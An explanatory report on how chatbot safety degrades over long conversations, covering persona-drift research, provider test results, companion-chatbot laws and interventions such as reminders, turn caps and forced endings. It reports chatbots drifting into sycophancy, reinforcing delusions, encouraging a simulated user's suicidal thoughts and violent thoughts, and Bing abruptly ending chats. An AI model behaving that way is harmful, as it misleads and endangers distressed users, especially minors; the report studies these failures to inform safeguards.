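Lu and colleagues also examined what moves a model along this direction. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just said, and less on where the model was before. If so, fifteen turns would not by themselves move the model, and it might return to normal if the user asked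 for a recipe. But a message late in an emotional conversation reflects what came before it, and the analysis didn't test whether including the model's earlier position would have improved the prediction, so the conversation's history could still have an effect.

Harmful replies were more likely, but not inevitable, when models moved away from the assistant end. In a separate test, Qwen and the other models played a character for one turn and were then asked a harmful question. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

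The researchers could also limit the movement. Whenever the position fell below a level typical of the ordinary assistant, their software raised it to that level. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, with no loss on tests of maths, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. For long conversations, the evidence consists of individual cases in which the limit reduced the drift. In one of them, Llama without the limit eventually encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

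All three are older open models, so anyone can inspect their internal calculations. An auditor would need the provider's cooperation to take the same measurement on a closed model such as ChatGPT.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Two months after its admission, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares two versions of GPT-5 in long conversations where the user asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI based the conversations on real situations and picked those most likely to make a model fail. The October version was safer than the August one, and its safety held up better as the conversations went on.

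OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations, but didn't say whether it was counting replies or conversations. If exactly 95% of conversations were reliable, one in 20 would fail. If instead exactly 95% of replies were reliable, and failures were independent, a conversation with 40 replies would have about an 87% chance of at least one failure.

Scores that don't account for conversation length also improved greatly between the same two versions. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which supplements the testing report published with the model, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% on mental health and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the August version's low scores.

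Outside researchers found improvement between model generations as well. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 showed less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions than ChatGPT-4o. Conversations could contain nearly the same total amount of a behaviour but differ greatly in how it developed from turn to turn. The results also differed considerably between the chat interface and the API, which software uses to access a model directly. Most automated tests use the API, so they may not measure the drift that users encounter.

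Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI typically tested GPT-5.1 on very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models, so the tests directly measured whether a model recovers from a bad start. On mental health, OpenAI found GPT-5.1 Instant slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 but better than the August one. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

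OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with simulated users who react to what the model writes, and counted every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that some of its earlier tests had become too easy to show further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in August the updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time in the self-harm conversations, which were designed to be difficult, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in unacceptable replies in its experiments with live use and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

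These scores combine early and late replies, so a model that fails evenly throughout can score the same as one that fails only at the end. The simulated user also reacts to each model's replies, so two models don't face the same conversation. For a fairer comparison in the July system card, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite only the last reply, so both models faced the same conversation. OpenAI predicted from this that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. But these rates are averages over conversations of every length, and long ones are probably a small minority.

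The next flagship model did better on a related problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains in conversations where typically no single message reveals a dangerous intention but the conversation as a whole does. It also reports that Astra resists manipulation better over longer exchanges. The first test rewards a model for changing its behaviour as the conversation develops. A question about medication doses should get a more cautious reply after ten messages of despair than at the start. A rule that required a chatbot to behave the same at turn 40 as at turn 1 would penalise that caution.

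Anthropic's recent system cards compare whole models in a similar way. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, although it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over many turns, but gave longer and more detailed replies than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

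Newer models are safer than those of mid-2025 on most of these measures, and memory didn't make GPT 5.1 more agreeable in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. It is harder to tell whether their safety still declines as a conversation grows longer, because a model can improve at both turn 1 and turn 40 without narrowing the gap between them. To show that the gap has closed, a provider would have to publish results by turn number, with the same user messages placed early in some conversations and late in others.

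## What do present laws require over a long conversation?

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve American states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by the start of September 2026. California and New York have each added a stricter second law since then, and China and the European Union have rules of their own. Most of the duties depend on how much time has passed or on the wording of a single reply, though a few depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. No clause in the Californian, New York or Oregon laws mentions praise or agreement that grows from turn to turn, so none of them directly covers the conversation about the smart meter.

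| Law | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Duty that matters most in a long conversation | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026; special duties towards minors end on 1 January 2027 | The provider knows the user is a minor | Reminder to take a break at least every three hours | Whether the reminder appears on time |
| California SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start on 1 July 2027 | The provider lets under-18s use the chatbot | Default time limits, memory off by default, reasonable measures against flattery and encouraging reliance | Settings, cut-offs, transcripts, records of the measures |
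| New York S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The user is a minor, or the provider has not checked | No flattery, no claimed relationship, no use of older personal information | Replies, and whether a test user's secret resurfaces the next day |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Takes effect in 2027 | A user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral | Additional intervention | The written protocol, and the reply to a second disclosure |
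| Connecticut | Takes effect in 2027 | Harmful interactions with minors are reasonably foreseeable | Do not offer the chatbot to minors | Whether a tester can produce the interaction |
| Colorado | Takes effect in 2027; draft rules published 11 August 2026 | Repeated or severe signs of crisis | Escalation procedure | The procedure, and its use in a test |
| China's Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Two hours of use; inducing dependence | Reminder; ban on inducing dependence | The reminder, but not dependence itself |
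| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In application since 2 February 2025 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Ban on the practice | Transcripts, plus evidence about the user's decision and the harm |

### Which chatbots and which users?

California's two laws both define a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, partly because it can sustain a relationship over repeated use. A chatbot can meet this definition without being designed for companionship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which ones it covers.

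Oregon's definition is narrower. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, and only if they keep information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about emotional topics falls outside the law, even if a user becomes dependent on it.

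The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), by contrast, covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, except narrow tools such as a customer service bot that can't go off topic. Tobey and colleagues describe similarly broad language in five other states, including Colorado and Connecticut.

The strictest duties protect only people under 18. In California, a provider must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. In New York, a provider must check that a user is an adult before offering them the features that the law defines as unsafe. The man with the smart meter would get New York's protections only if the provider had never checked his age.

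Some protections also apply to adults. All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's older chatbot law, in effect since November 2025, also requires reminding users of any age at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

### Reminders and time limits

California's first chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a provider to remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. SB 1119 deletes this duty, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the new protections for children start on 1 July 2027. Unless another statute does so, California will not require break reminders for minors during the six months between.

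From July, a child's account will by default allow one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all of a provider's companion chatbots, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). A parent can change either limit, but the defaults stay if no parent's account is linked to the child's.

The one-hour limit changed during drafting from a conversation to a session. The June version allowed one hour on "a single conversation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). A session ends when the child stops, even though the conversation can stay open for months. But the enacted law doesn't define how long a pause has to be before the next message starts a new session.

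Suppose a 14-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for 50 minutes four times in one day, with meals and homework in between. SB 243 times its reminders over "continuing" interactions, so a provider could argue that the count restarts with each session and that it never has to remind her. Oregon requires a reminder for minors after every three hours "of interaction", so she arguably gets one, because her sessions total three hours and 20 minutes. None of her sessions exceeds SB 1119's default session limit, but its default daily limit stops her 20 minutes into the third.

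An inspector with a test account could check all of these by timing conversations, once someone defines what counts as a pause. Another clause in SB 1119 will be harder to check. It requires the chatbot to remind a child that it is an AI "periodically during extended interactions" but sets no interval, whereas SB 243 set one.

China's interim Measures on human-like AI services require a reminder after two hours. The trials of chatbot use do not specifically support setting a reminder at one, two or three hours.

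### Three ways to forbid the same sentence

Most of the American laws on chatbots and minors are aimed at statements like "I missed you," said by a chatbot to a 13-year-old who has been away for a day. The laws differ in what triggers liability.

In New York, a single sentence from a chatbot may be enough to break the law, which prohibits design features that "at any point" generate outputs suggesting that the chatbot experiences human emotions. A strict reading bans every such output, while a reading that stresses the word "feature" requires some built-in tendency to produce them. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the Future of Privacy Forum's point that a single unexpected output might make a provider liable. If a chatbot produces such an output in one reply in 1,000, a child who receives 50 replies a day will see one about every 20 days. On the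 strict reading, nearly every provider with regular young users would break the law.

California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be capable of emotion. A single slip doesn't settle whether the provider complied, so an inspector would want to know how often slips happen and what the provider did about them. "Claiming" is also narrower than New York's "suggesting", and a lawyer could argue that "I missed you" is a figure of speech rather than a claim to feel emotion. Oregon has a reasonable-measures test too, but the statements it covers include those that simulate emotional dependence on the user, and "I missed you" fits that description well.

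Connecticut's test applies to a companion chatbot before anyone has used it. According to Tobey and colleagues, a provider may not offer the chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, and Connecticut lists more of these interactions than other states do. California's legislature passed a similar test in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

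A capability test can cover harms that appear only late in a conversation. A chatbot that encourages self-harm only after 200 turns is still capable of doing so, even if its first 199 replies were fine. But language models are capable of almost anything on rare occasions. If a provider's own tests turn up a listed interaction once in 10,000 replies, and minors receive a million replies a day, the provider can foresee about 100 such interactions daily. Taken literally, the test would keep most general-purpose chatbots away from minors, so a court would probably have to decide how rare these interactions must be for a chatbot to pass.

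### Duties that depend on earlier turns

Oregon has the clearest duty that depends on what has already happened. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to the 988 crisis line (or, for under-25s, possibly to a youth line). If the user "continues to express" such thoughts after that, the provider's protocol must provide for a further intervention based on clinical best practices. The duty protects adults as well as minors. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

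Oregon's duty to intervene arises only when a user mentions suicide again after a referral, so an inspector can't check it from one reply. A test conversation with two disclosures is enough for a basic check. The duty applies if the user "continues", but the law doesn't specify over what period. Mentioning suicide again five minutes later plainly counts, but doing so three weeks later in a new chat may or may not, and a chatbot without persistent memory would treat that as the first time. The law also doesn't specify the intervention. The provider writes the protocol, so the duty mainly governs the provider's internal process, even though what the user says triggers it.

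Oregon also requires providers to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from responding with unsolicited messages of loneliness, distress or guilt when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete their account. To check this, an inspector needs only the minor's request and what follows it. The same law restricts rewards and affirmations, on a variable schedule or otherwise, if their purpose is to maximise the time a minor spends with the chatbot. A transcript can show the schedule, but evidence of the purpose is more likely to be in the company's planning documents.

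New York's rule on memory bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters if it acquired the information from the user more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session. The rule covers earlier turns in the same conversation as well as stored profiles, so after twelve hours a provider would have to remove such information from the text the model reads or find a way to make the model ignore it.

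S9051B's restriction on mental health information more than twelve hours old could prevent a chatbot from recognising danger. Suppose a boy says on Monday that he wants to die and asks on Tuesday how many tablets are in a packet. The Monday message makes the Tuesday question alarming, but the restriction applies to it, and S9051B has no exception for safety. Under the same restriction, a provider would find it hard to meet Oregon's duty to respond when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts over several days, so a provider serving both states may need two versions of its memory system.

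SB 1119 avoids this problem. Its definition of persistent conversational memory excludes information necessary to ensure the child's safety. The provider must disable the rest by default, but the bill appears to allow it for users aged 16 and 17 if the provider has effective guardrails against "degradation of the operator's child safety measures". Those guardrails may prevent memory from reinforcing earlier conversations on risky topics, or they may be technical controls backed by research, "including limits on multiturn conversations".

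This clause is the closest any of the American texts comes to a rule on drift. It requires providers to guard against the kind of decline that OpenAI has admitted, but only if they offer memory to older teenagers. A provider that switches memory off has no duty under the clause, even if its chatbot gets worse over 300 turns in one afternoon. The law also gives no measure of "effective", so two providers could set very different standards and both claim to comply.

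### Rules about harm and about the provider's own process

None of the state laws quoted here sets a maximum share of users who may become dependent. The closest thing to a rule on outcomes is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative practices when they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The practice must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and must have the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

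Recital 29 in the act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles, covers harms that accumulate over time, whether or not the provider intended them. This would help in a case where a user stops taking medication after three weeks of encouragement, even if no single day did much damage. But anyone bringing a case would still have to identify a technique. That is difficult in the smart meter conversation, because the chatbot told no lies and a habit of agreeing that nobody planned is hard to call purposefully manipulative. They would also have to show that the man's letter, or the beliefs behind it, did him significant harm.

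China's ban on inducing dependence has a similar difficulty. An inspector can see a chatbot asking a user to stay, but showing that it induced dependence requires evidence about the user's life and about what would have happened otherwise.

California relies more on the provider's own process. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot that children may use, a provider must assess the risk of several harms, including severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". It must describe how it tested for them and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. Independent audits follow later. The section on risk assessment does not mention long conversations, so a provider could test thousands of single replies, explain why it thought that sufficient, and plausibly argue that it had done the assessment. Its measures could still be challenged on whether they "reasonably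 mitigate" the risks.

Under the June draft, according to the committee's analysis, the provider would by default have notified a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm, including severe psychological harm. That wording could have applied to a pattern built up over many sessions. The enacted trigger is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and even then the provider can connect the child to a crisis line instead of notifying the parent. The narrower trigger reduces false alarms, but a child's slow withdrawal from everyone except the chatbot does not trigger a notice on its own.

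### The definitions on one exchange

On Monday, a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that her best friend left her out of a birthday party. She pastes in a draft message that would end the friendship. The chatbot replies that the message is honest and beautifully written, that she understands people better than most adults do, and that it's proud of her. On Thursday, she writes that nobody else gets her. The chatbot says it's glad she feels understood after such a hard week and tells her to come back whenever she needs to talk.

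New York prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word. The comparison with most adults is flattery in any ordinary sense, since one message about a party can't support it, but "beautifully written" might be true. The pride is harder to classify. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum uses a nearly identical case, a chatbot telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", to show how encouragement and forbidden flattery overlap. A New York inspector wouldn't have to decide whether the pride is flattery, because another clause prohibits suggesting a human emotion. The phrase "such a hard week" also uses what the girl confided three days earlier. The vague flattery clause will therefore often matter less than the clearer ones around it.

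SB 1119 prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This allows the compliment on the girl's writing but probably not the one about adults. The law doesn't define "context". If it means only her latest message, an inspector can judge each reply alone. If it includes the conversation so far, praise that was proportionate at first could become disproportionate by its tenth repetition. The text doesn't exclude the second reading, which may be a regulator's best way to address escalating validation under the enacted law, at least for children.

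California's lawmakers had a more detailed definition in June. The committee's analysis defines "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. Such validation is "excessively sycophantic" if it is likely to have the substantial effect of impairing the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

The June definition would have been harder to apply to the girl's conversation, although it looks more precise. No reader can tell from the two replies whether their main effect is to keep her coming back, or whether they impair her judgement about her friend. Answering the first question would take usage data or an experiment, and answering the second would take something like the trials of sycophantic advice. The enacted wording dropped both tests, so an inspector can now apply the clause by reading the conversation, but inspectors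 will disagree more.

The term "emotional dependence" is also misleading, because in Oregon's law it means that the chatbot pretends to depend on the user. The chatbot never does that in the exchange, though it would have if it had said "I've been lost without you." China's ban addresses the girl's own growing dependence, as does, less directly, SB 1119's clause against encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an open invitation to come back and talk counts as encouragement.

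Oregon's clause on simulated emotional dependence is also oddly placed. It is one of the listed examples in a ban on statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. If a chatbot says "I'm only software, but I'd be lost without you", a provider could argue that the ban doesn't apply because the chatbot has fooled nobody. The better reading is probably that the statement is forbidden anyway, because simulated emotional dependence is on the list.

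None of these definitions covers the chatbot's failure to ask whether the friend might have had a reason, or whether the girl had spoken to her. A chatbot that flattered nobody could fail to ask the same questions.

### The vagueness objection

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, or that lets officials enforce it as they please. They are stricter when the law restricts speech. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says S9051B's vague language raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment.

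CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, made the fullest objection to the New York bill while it was still before the legislature. It argued that companies could not objectively tell when a reply puts flattery above a user's safety, draws on "matters personal to the user" or simulates companionship. It said this uncertainty might lead companies to remove tutoring and language tools for minors, who might then turn to unregulated foreign companion chatbots. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools.

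The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed addresses one of CCIA's complaints by prohibiting flattery towards minors outright, rather than weighing it against safety. CCIA is unlikely to welcome this change, because the rule is somewhat easier to apply but forbids much more, including harmless compliments. CCIA also warned that a ban on encouraging users to "self-isolate" could cover public health advice, such as telling a feverish teenager to stay at home. This is one of its weaker points, because the signed text lists self-isolation alongside keeping secrets and avoiding help, so a court would probably read it as withdrawal from other people.

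Independent commentators share some of the concern. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum notes that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. The researchers who studied the chat logs of people harmed by chatbots had the same difficulty and had to drop almost half of their planned message features. However, some of the features they could clearly define describe the kinds of behaviour that these laws are meant to prevent.

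A law can also be clear but too broad. Brinsa cites another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. New York's memory rule seems to forbid the chatbot from using its memory of the allergy to warn the child. Adding definitions wouldn't help, but a safety exception like California's would.

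Supporters of broadly worded laws base their case on how children become attached to chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that chatbots simulate intimacy through emotional mirroring, persistent validation and constant availability. Children who begin with homework and move on to personal matters may come to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. If so, a list of forbidden phrases would miss most of what creates the attachment, and a law limited to products sold as companions would not cover the homework chatbot. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* likewise describes the bill as covering many of the ways chatbots create emotional connections with minors.

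The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* describes the targets of SB 1119 as emotionally manipulative outputs that tend to foster reliance and isolation. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. The committee's analysis also cites a letter in which 42 state attorneys general called sycophantic outputs dark patterns, meaning designs that impair people's autonomy.

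The supporters are right that the components of an unhealthy attachment are often ordinary on their own. New York responds by forbidding the components. If a chatbot may never flatter a child, its flattery can't escalate, so an inspector doesn't have to measure a trend. But this works only if every harmful pattern contains something forbidden. The smart meter conversation would go wrong in much the same way without its one compliment on the man's careful record.

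S9051B lets the attorney general add features to the prohibited list and issue rules to carry out the law. Worked examples in those rules would answer much of the objection that the law is vague. They could start with whether a chatbot may tell a child that it is proud of her, and whether one slip in a thousand replies counts as a feature.

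## Do reminders, time limits and forced endings protect users?

An inspector can check a break reminder or a daily limit with a clock, without deciding what counts as flattery. But a timer protects people only if the time it measures is related to harm and the interruption helps them.

Limits on session length may target the wrong behaviour. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 about their habits and whether they felt dependent on chatbots. The 74 who said they did typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and their use had grown more over time. The two groups did not clearly differ in how long they spent in a single sitting.

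This result is partly circular, because participants described frequent, habitual use as part of what dependence means. The team also counted only large differences between the groups, so session length may still matter somewhat. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship. Still, a session timer would miss the 14-year-old who has four 50-minute sessions a day, even though that user behaves more like the dependent group than someone who has one long session on a Sunday.

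### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Laws that require these reminders are based on the assumption that people become less attached if they remember they are talking to a machine. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to studies in which people knew their companion was not human and formed strong attachments anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or spread gossip at school, and confiding makes people feel closer, so reminding them that it isn't human could strengthen their attachment.

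They also warn that a reminder may hurt someone who has nobody else to talk to. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues wrote of feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" for lack of anyone else. Campos-Castillo suggests that, in the most extreme case, a user who is told that the companion doesn't exist in this reality might think of leaving this reality to join it. She cites a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed that wish.

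Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have not tested any of this in an experiment, and they accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how to word them. Their argument mainly concerns people who know what they are talking to. Someone who believes the chatbot is conscious has a different problem, but the usual reminder that it isn't human doesn't address that belief either, since a conscious AI would still not be human.

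### Warnings and prompts to take a break

Designers have tried many kinds of interruption. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a message after 20 minutes with the choice to exit or continue, and a screen that gradually dims after long unintended use so that people can prepare to stop. The message is similar to the break reminders in the chatbot laws, and anyone can dismiss it with a tap.

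Some people dislike stronger measures. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (Sarker, Dey and Mukta, 2025) found that 19.3% of 109 people would not use any app that limited their phone use, because they did not want restrictions or found such apps annoying. The researchers built a gentler app that shows people their own usage in notifications, but they describe their three-week experiment as only a proof of concept.

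A warning about the chatbot's conduct may be more useful than one about the time. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each turn, with some of the recent conversation, to a second language model, by default from a different company. If that model finds flattery, claims to human feelings or a dozen other problems, the extension puts a small label under the reply, which the user can click for an explanation.

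In a two-week study of 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms. One wrote that after seeing how many replies were flattering, they stopped putting so much emotion into their messages. But greater awareness did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. Elangovan and colleagues also note that people tend to stop paying attention to warnings that are frequent or poorly matched to the situation. Users could easily start to ignore a reminder that appears every three hours whatever they are discussing.

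### China's limits on gaming

China has tested compulsory limits on a far larger scale, though for video games. From November 2019, game companies had to limit under-18s to an hour and a half of online play a day (three hours on public holidays) and block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined play records from the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, and covered 7.04 billion hours of play by about 2.4 billion player profiles. Profiles outnumber people in China because each player has a separate one for each game.

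Zendle and colleagues defined heavy play in advance as at least four hours a day on at least six days a week, and decided that only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play would matter in practice. The share of profiles with heavy play in a given week rose slightly, from 0.77% to 0.88%, a 14% increase in the odds. Belgium, Poland and Sweden had larger increases over the same period, so the researchers don't conclude that the rule backfired. They found no reduction in heavy play among 10,000 regular players whom they followed through the change, or after September 2021, when China cut the allowance to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

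The records don't include players' ages. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults could mask a change among children, but they still think the most likely explanation is that the rule didn't work. That conclusion may be too confident. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of play time in its games in September 2020. If minors were also 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data, and every one of them stopped, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Before the rule began, heavy play often varied by more than that from week to week. The true share of minors may have been higher in 2019, but the study could still have missed a rule that worked well.

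Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, reached the opposite conclusion about the 2021 rule. They surveyed 2,715 young people with an average age of just under 11. About 94% reported complying, and average play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. However, children may be reluctant to admit to breaking a national rule. If the average covers all seven days, 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, more than the three hours online that the rule allows in an ordinary week. Zhou and colleagues say the reported time may include offline games, which could explain the gap.

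Neither study shows whether children were better off for playing less, or how many got around the rules, for instance by borrowing an adult's account or moving to games from small companies that didn't check ages. California's coming default limit of two hours a day has a similar gap, because it applies only within one provider's companion chatbots, so a child who reaches it can switch to another provider's.

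### Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations

Microsoft, by contrast, limited conversations because its chatbot misbehaved in long ones. The company released the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into an unintended tone. Microsoft suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes imitated the tone of the user's messages.

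Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* then announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. At the end of a session, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Users asked for longer conversations, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that "a handful of cases" had prompted the cap. It also added a counter under each reply so that the limit wouldn't surprise users. The limits rose to 10 and 120 in March (Digital Trends, 2023) and were 30 and 300 by June (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Meanwhile, Microsoft also changed the system itself, including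 by adding tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*.

None of these announcements gives the rate of bad replies before and after the cap, so its effect is hard to judge. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reported that Microsoft was investigating bizarre and harmful replies from the chatbot, by then called Copilot. This was a year later, and the product had changed in many other ways, so the incident is poor evidence that relaxing the cap did any damage.

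Clearing the conversation almost certainly stops a model from building on its earlier mistakes in that session. It also removes earlier warning signs, such as a mention of suicide six turns ago. The man who suspected his electricity meter sent six messages, so under the original cap his request for a complaint letter would have opened a new session. That session would have left out the chatbot's earlier agreement with him, but also its statement that research had found no effect. He could have described his sleep diary again and would probably still have got his letter.

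The cap did even less about dependence, which wasn't its purpose. A person could still have had ten five-turn conversations a day.

### Responding to what people write

A provider can also interrupt a conversation because of its content. Bing did this crudely in the weeks after its release, going silent when users mentioned "feelings" or its internal code name, Sydney, according to The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023). Gizmodo reports that when a reporter asked whether she could call it Sydney, Bing ended its reply with "This conversation is over. Goodbye."

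That was rude to a journalist, but it could be much worse for someone in distress. Morrin and colleagues compare a chatbot's abrupt refusal to discuss suicide to a psychotherapist walking out. In psychotherapy, they write, premature or imposed endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and patients tend to do better when they and their therapist repair a breakdown in their relationship. People who contact crisis lines often improve during the conversation, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement and any follow-up care. Morrin and colleagues note that none of this proves that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

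The comparison with therapy is loose. Patients who are doing badly may be more likely to leave, which would link leaving to worse outcomes even if leaving did no harm. A therapist is also trained to help, whereas a chatbot may contribute to the harm. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, chatbots sometimes encouraged users' violent thoughts, and ending a conversation like that is different from ending one with a crisis worker. Crisis lines are the closer comparison because they also involve a distressed person talking to a stranger, but most chatbots can't arrange further help as a crisis worker can.

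Forced endings may be hardest on people who are already attached to a chatbot, the users whom a rule on dependence is supposed to protect. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who confided in a companion chatbot could become sad or distressed, particularly if confiding had made them attached to it or if they got a reply they didn't expect. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations grew faster among people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot.

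A chatbot can often refuse a dangerous request without ending the conversation. If a user asks how to tie a noose, it can withhold the instructions, ask whether the user is safe and keep talking. An inspector can check the transcript to see whether it did so. A referral to a crisis line is just as easy to check. Given the evidence on crisis lines, a referral could plausibly help, but only if the person makes contact. Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to record whether people engage with the support they are offered, which a transcript often won't show.

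Switching to a safer model keeps the conversation going, but the new model may have to continue from a transcript in which the old one repeatedly gave in to the user. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 on conversations that already contained bad replies from older models, which comes close to measuring whether a switch would work. A sudden change of tone could still upset a user who is attached to the chatbot.

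Notifying a parent brings in someone who can see whether the child is sleeping or going to school. But it may also lead the child to say less, which is a reason to notify parents only when there is serious danger, as California does.

Ending the conversation makes most sense when the chatbot is doing harm and the provider can't correct it. Even then, the provider could explain why the conversation is ending and give the user a way to reach a person.

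### Screening for one-sided attachment

All of these responses need a trigger. A keyword is enough for some crises, but attachment builds up more gradually. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a screen for parasocial relationships, meaning one-sided attachments to a character. After every message from either side, a language model judges whether the whole conversation so far shows such a relationship. The software repeats this check five times because the model's answers vary, and it stops the conversation or rewrites the reply if enough of the answers are yes.

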